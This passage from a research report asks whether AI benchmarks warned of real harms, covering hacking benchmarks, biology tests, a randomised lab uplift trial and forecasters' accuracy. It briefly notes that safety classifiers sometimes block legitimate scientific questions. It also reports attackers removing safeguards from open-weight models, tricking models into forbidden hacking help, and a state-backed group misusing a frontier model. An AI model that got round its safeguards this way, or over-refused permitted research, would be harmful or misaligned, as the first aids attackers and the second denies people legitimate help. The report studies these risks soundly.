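The attackers used capabilities that frontier models had shown long before. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, largely because attackers could combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

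Open-weight models matter here because users can remove their safeguards. A company that runs a closed model can monitor and ban users and improve the model's defences. For instance, OpenAI reports that in a test of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A developer can't add such protection to copies of a model that other people already have.

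AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On the ranges, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

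This lag accounts for much of the delay between ability and misuse. Closed models reached GLM-5.2's level between November 2025 and February 2026, the open model reached it in June, and attacks rose from September. The ability took 4 to 7 months to become freely available, and attackers took about 3 more months to use it widely, for a total delay of 7 to 10 months. The state-backed group behind the espionage campaign did not have to wait for an open model, because it had found a way to use a frontier model directly.

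The match could be partly a coincidence. Older open models may have been good enough for attacks on well-known weaknesses, and attackers using resold access to closed models would face no lag. Price may also have mattered more than skill. A full run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus. Benchmarks that report only success rates do not show such a change in price.

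If the lag stays the same, open models will match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open models will reproduce the jump that began in April, so these dates are rough. But the estimate makes range scores more useful for planning, because defenders can treat a closed model's score as a warning of what attackers may soon be able to do with unrestricted open models.

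### The dates

The July intrusion is the best criterion event for the whole group because it has an exact date and the models acted without human direction. The signal date for The Last Ones is the date AISI published results that included Opus 4.6, which completed half of the steps. On CyberGym, Opus 4.5 achieved the first confirmed score above 20%.

| Benchmark | Release | Signal date | Saturation date | Criterion event | Lead time |
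|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | August 2024 | Between August 2024 and November 2025, probably early 2025 | February 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | 8 to 23 months |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | June to November 2025 | Nearly, by April 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | 8 to 13 months |
| AISI's cyber time horizon | First estimate of the trend by November 2025 | Unknown | About April 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Unknown |
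| The Last Ones | By April 2026 | February to April 2026 | By July 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
| ExploitGym | May 2026 | May to September 2026 | Not by September 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | 2 to −2 months |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | −5 months |

The same signal dates give these lead times, in months, for the other three events.

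| Benchmark | Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Surge in flaws, April 2026 | Rise in attacks, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 0 to 15 | 5 to 20 | 10 to 25 |
| CyberGym | 0 to 5 | 5 to 10 | 10 to 15 |
| The Last Ones | −3 to −5 | 0 to 2 | 5 to 7 |
| ExploitGym | −6 to −10 | −1 to −5 | 4 to 0 |
| Zero Energy | −13 | −8 | −3 |

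## Biology tests and laboratory trials

Researchers could check AI hacking scores against the real cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026. They have no comparable event for biology tests, which are meant to give early warning that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack. The nearest substitute is an uplift trial, which compares people working with and without AI. Such a trial could show that AI enables beginners to do advanced laboratory work, which is the kind of change the tests are supposed to predict.

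### What the tests ask

Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) and found that three public tests appear most often in developers' safety reports. The simplest is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, from 2024. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, all about potentially hazardous knowledge. Its makers intended it partly for research on making models forget such knowledge. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than a real task.

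LAB-Bench, also from 2024, tests whether a model could be a useful research assistant in ordinary biology. Its questions involve reading figures, working with DNA sequences and planning experiments. In one part, the model has to find errors that the makers inserted into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors are much like real ones, and point out that someone in a laboratory could look up the correct procedure.

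The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from April 2025, is much harder. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 virologists. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, it has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a picture, and asks what would explain or fix the problem. The developers tried to write questions whose answers are not on the internet. They left out explicitly hazardous material, so the test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge" and not the ability to carry out an attack, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts it.

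Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them when the test came out. Because the experts scored so low, a model passes the average expert at a score of about 20%, when it still has most of the scale left to climb.

In early 2023, models mostly scored below experts on the older biology tests. By June 2025 they scored clearly above experts, and Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated. VCT was the exception, and developers still use it. The Beam report, from November 2026, gives VCT results only for the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in its version of the test.

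### What the scores leave out

Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on these tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. One reason is that written tests cannot measure physical skill. This is part of what biologists call tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and usually learned by practice. Sceptics argue that a beginner with perfect written advice would still lack it. They also object that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention.

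Neither objection is conclusive. Many people already have access to laboratories, and the virologists Ho and Berg consulted did not rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that “tacit knowledge” covers very different abilities. A beginner can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years to develop. Treating both as a single barrier overstates how hard it is to overcome.

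Companies also run their own tests, but outsiders can learn little from them. In one trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured how much better people planned the acquisition of a biological weapon with the model's help. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that, or 125%. Anthropic did not publish the scoring rules, so nobody outside the company can tell what such a score means. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

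### The precautions of 2025

Two developers nevertheless took precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. The precautions included classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because the model's knowledge had improved so much that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", though it did not claim that the model was that dangerous.

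OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can act on a computer. The company rated the product's biological capability as "high", sooner than forecasters had expected, and added safeguards. It said this was a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Neither company could still cite failed tests as reassurance that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Ho and Berg thought this largely justified Anthropic's decision, although they did not consider the tests strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic later lost the same reassurance about AI research with Claude Opus 4.6.

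### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the first large test of what such scores mean in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Earlier laboratory studies involved ten people or fewer.

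The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions.

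The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which together represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

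The interval is so wide because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for, a floor effect that can occur in laboratory trials too. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

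Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group had completed the step. They then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it still makes a very large average effect unlikely.

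The result was also out of date when it appeared in February 2026. By then o3 was ten months old, and even GPT-5, which participants could use only for about the last two weeks, was six months old. No later laboratory trial of this size seems to have been published. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared a frontier model with ordinary internet access, with 527 teams of non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The developer had not yet released the model, so large uplift studies can at least begin before a release.

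### How both results can be right

The same kind of help makes a large difference on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised beginners' accuracy on written biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On VCT, beginners scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them. The virologists averaged 22.1%, lower than the beginners with models, though they answered only questions in their own fields.

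Laboratory trials can miss gains that written tests detect, partly because a project succeeds only if a person makes the right plan and then carries it out correctly. Suppose AI doubles the chance of a right plan from 30% to 60%, but only one in ten people can carry it out. A written test would show the doubling clearly, but the project success rate would rise only from 3% to 6%. In groups of 75, that is about two successes against four or five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

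Benchmark questions also contain the technical terms and details that an expert would know to provide. A beginner may not know what to ask, or notice that an answer is wrong. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although pictures can help a model identify what went wrong. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show movements that text can only describe.

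The models were also worse in practice than their scores implied. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reanalysed the DNA task using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials, a problem a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but many had also requested others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up using the right materials and method, and 12 of them completed the task.

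This changes the estimate of how hard the manual work was. The success rate at the manual stage is 21% if 56 people reached it with a workable plan, but 41% if only 29 did. The higher figure may be too high for an average beginner, since those who chose correctly may also have been more skilful. Still, bad advice appears to have stopped many people who, going by Hong and colleagues' figures, would seem to have failed at the manual work.

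Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. SecureBio helped create VCT, so it has some interest in showing that such scores matter. But the reanalysis also shows a weakness in the test, because models that outscored nearly all virologists gave poor advice on a basic choice that VCT did not cover.

Working scientists' experience seems to fit the trial better than the written tests. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but it helps them less in the laboratory.

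### What experts expected

Experts underestimated AI's scores and overestimated its results in the trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Most thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on VCT until after 2030, but o3 had already matched that team when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025.

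The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026. The experts gave the higher estimate in response to a hypothetical question, not after learning that AI had matched the team.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial and to revise their forecasts. The table gives their median forecasts of the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks.

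| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, although there were only 17 of them. They greatly overestimated what beginners could do even without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn.

Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Even the initial median was surprisingly low, because o3 had by then met the condition that experts in an earlier survey had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The surveys had different respondents, and the later one's definition of an outbreak also included economic damage, so they are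 not strictly comparable. But the difference suggests that experts took a high VCT score less seriously once a model had achieved it than when it was hypothetical.

### Early warning or false alarm

The tests arguably raised a false alarm, because models outscored experts on them and two companies introduced costly safeguards, but the best experiment then found that AI gave beginners no clear benefit. Safeguards also sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already warned against basing policy on assessments that lacked a sound theory of how AI would lead to physical harm, and called for realistic experiments with proper controls.

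The first objection to waiting for a trial to find a large effect is that a company would then have to release its models without tested safeguards or delay them. Recent classifiers for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, according to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

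Missing a biological danger is also far worse than raising a false alarm, an argument reported in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the median expert put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, or 0.4% if companies also protected their models and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. For an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, the difference is 850 expected deaths a year. Even if AI has only a one in twenty chance of becoming that capable, the precautions would save about 40 lives a year on average. These are experts' guesses, and part of the benefit comes from the screening, but an epidemic could also kill far more than 100,000 people.

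The trial also covered only the danger from beginners, who may not be the people AI helps most, because a trained scientist can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. After testing an OpenAI model before its release in 2026, SecureBio concluded that the model's help with planning for expert users remained a critical concern. In September, Anthropic reported that it had blocked five cases of worrying biological research with Claude, and Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists. These cases show that the concern about experts is not purely theoretical, but they do not show that any of the users intended an attack or would have succeeded.

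On balance, the scores were a false alarm about what beginners could do with AI in mid-2025. They would have been a poor basis for claiming that amateurs could now make weapons, but it was reasonable to prepare safeguards in response to them. Anthropic and OpenAI had said only that they could no longer rule out the danger, and the trial's interval was too wide to refute that.

The absence of an attack will not settle the dispute for a long time. The chance of ten years without a large human-caused epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish between the two risk levels. Both sides could also explain such a decade, since the safeguards may have worked.

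A repeat of the trial with current models would be more informative. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. If the true rates were 7% with AI and 5% without it, a trial would need roughly 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if AI raised the rate from 5% to 25%, a trial of the original size would almost certainly detect it. The forecasters said such a result would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. Given the models' improvement since 2025, a second null result would strongly support the sceptics.

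METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what benchmark scores mean. Trials with experts would be harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Newer benchmarks are closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which a model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. These tests may show whether the models' advice has improved, but not whether a beginner can follow it.

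### The dates

The criterion event is a laboratory trial that finds a clear benefit to beginners, and no trial has found one yet. If none does by April 2027, VCT's signal would count as a false alarm under the 24-month limit that Kaminsky and colleagues used for currency crises.

| Benchmark | Release | Signal date | Saturation date | Criterion event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 2024 | By June 2025 | Largely, by June 2025 | Clear uplift for beginners in a laboratory: not yet | Undefined |
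| LAB-Bench | 2024 | By June 2025 | Largely, by June 2025 | Clear uplift for beginners in a laboratory: not yet | Undefined |
| VCT | April 2025 | April 2025 | Not by June 2025 | Clear uplift for beginners in a laboratory: not yet | Undefined |

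## What forecasters made of benchmark trends

Benchmark results are useful as a warning only to people who can interpret them. In biology, experts underestimated AI's scores on a written virology test and overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts of both benchmark scores and what those scores would mean in practice, before anyone knew the results.

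### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released MATH, commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question by predicting the best scores on 30 June of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The forecasters had expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They had expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the best score was about 68%. Their forecasts had treated scores that high as very unlikely on both benchmarks.

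The MATH result came out on the last day that counted. One day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. Even so, the forecasters had badly misjudged how soon such a jump could happen. Steinhardt separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score, and the group gave a roughly three-in-four chance that it would still be below 50.3%. Samotsvety was free to give very wide ranges, which Hypermind's software had prevented contestants from entering.

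The contestants did overestimate progress at recognising images that had been altered to fool a model. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters overestimated the pace of progress.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the MATH result was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and that the MMLU result was somewhat above his median. Metaculus forecasts were about as accurate as his, while Hypermind's were again far too low on MMLU. One contestant commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

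### Superforecasters against AI experts

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the outcomes that later occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
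| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they followed the news. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH missed the jump to 50%, which came out just before those forecasts were due.

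In both groups, the typical member did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes, so its success does not show that it would have predicted the AI results. On MATH, a line through the scores from August 2021 to just before the jump would have been almost flat.

### The survey for 2025

The website AI Digest and researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey of forecasts for 2025. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 during that time. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report 421 respondents, whom they reached through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks.

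The respondents were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. Epoch AI found that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

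The table shows their forecasts for the end of 2025. OSWorld tests AI systems on simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The last column refers to the respondents who also gave a range they considered 80% likely to contain the outcome.

| Benchmark | Starting score (after o3) | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
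| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

These forecasts were good for a year of rapid change, and their ranges were about the right width. Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecasts had similar errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and were much too low on RE-Bench.

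The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 had a median about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. The overall median fell between the two. The five results are also not independent, because models that improve on one benchmark usually improve on the others.

Cybench was the clearest miss. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen explanations that respondents gave. Some respondents relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. A third reason is that the survey gave 35% as the best score when the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged. If respondents had expected the same 27-point gain from 45%,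 they would have forecast 72% instead of 62%, so the outdated figure could explain about half of their 20-point error.

These starting scores also show that scores on Cybench had passed 20% by the end of 2024, not in early 2025. That was 19 to 23 months before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. They argued that companies trained for the test and that scores climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and doubts that faulty tasks held scores down. OpenAI's later audit makes this explanation more plausible, although a model eventually reached 95%.

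### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

The second half of the survey covered OpenAI's risk ratings, which ranged from low to critical, and AI's effects outside the laboratory. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI's hacking rating rise? | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
| Will its model autonomy rating rise? | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
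| Will its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rise? | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| Will its persuasion rating rise? | Medium | 40% likely | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

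If the first three ratings were independent, the forecasts would imply a 12% chance that all three would rise. But a stronger model could raise all of them, so the ratings are probably not independent, and the result is only mildly surprising.

The evidence does not establish Epoch AI's conclusion that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts make weapons. OpenAI called its "high" rating for biology a precaution, and the Active Site trial found no clear benefit for beginners. The respondents may have judged the models correctly but underestimated how cautious OpenAI would be. The forecasting question may not even have an answer. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that they would be unable to settle the question.

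Respondents made their largest error on revenue, and only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome. Some may have predicted total revenue for the year, which would be lower than annualised revenue. But of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the year's total.

An outdated baseline explains more of the error. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion and close 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold.

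The choice of respondents cannot explain this error, because people who expect rapid AI progress should, if anything, have overestimated revenue. It better explains the forecasts of public concern. People who worry about AI may expect others to start worrying too, and some respondents predicted that job losses would cause a surge in concern. The error in those forecasts was small in absolute terms, equivalent to the difference between 20 people and about six in a poll of 1,000.

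Epoch AI also suggests that respondents had less good data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. This is plausible for revenue, since the survey listed only four past figures from OpenAI. More data would have helped less with the risk ratings, because they depended on a company's decisions.

### Results from 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the survey's subjects as benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work). Nobody can fully score the survey's forecasts until the year ends, but some forecasts by another panel have already proved wrong.

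The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five correct answers out of 15. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be from about 12% to 62%.

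In April and May 2026 the panel predicted METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. That is a doubling every seven months, which matches the long-run trend, although METR had already measured much faster growth since 2024. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

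Todd, one of the panellists, explains his errors in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September. He had assumed that progress would fall partway back to its slower pace from before 2024. He had also failed to appreciate the floor effect, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected for this effect by the end of 2025.

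Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it projected that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

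The largest error concerned mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. He notes that AI appears to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids, in September 2026. The computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had made two mistakes. He expected AI to take longer to score highly on FrontierMath, and he expected a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas. Even a perfect forecast of the scores would not have corrected the second mistake, because it was about what a high score would mean.

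Predictions about the world can also be hard to judge afterwards. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She first thought she had clearly been wrong, then found the matter more ambiguous (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

### Agreement on scores, disagreement on meaning

The 2025 respondents were about right on benchmarks, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. The AI Futures Project calls it naive to infer from their benchmark accuracy that 2030 is about right too. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The 2022 tournament also showed no link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

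Forecasters can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median date of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI says a crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. Someone with Erdil's view can expect every current test to saturate soon and still think most of the work needed for human-level AI involves abilities the tests don't measure.

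A correct benchmark forecast does little to settle an argument between people who disagree about what the result would mean. Suppose two people both think a benchmark is 90% likely to saturate by 2027. One believes saturation would mean a 50% chance of automated research soon afterwards, the other believes 5%, and both rule out automated research if the benchmark doesn't saturate. Their overall estimates are 45% and 4.5%. If the benchmark does saturate, the estimates rise to 50% and 5%, and the gap between them grows from 40.5 to 45 percentage points.

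METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight people experienced in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

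Both groups said that a score above human level on RE-Bench would hardly change their estimates, because many already expected one by 2027. If AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, their median estimates would be 20.5% and 18%. Such a result would therefore remove most of the disagreement about speed.

The survey also asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every such event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had tripled in speed. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability, while many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme effects. The survey had only 18 participants, so the exact figures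 mean little.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives more weight to uplift in coding than to METR's time horizon when predicting the full automation of coding. The time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, but it is less clear how long a horizon full automation would require.
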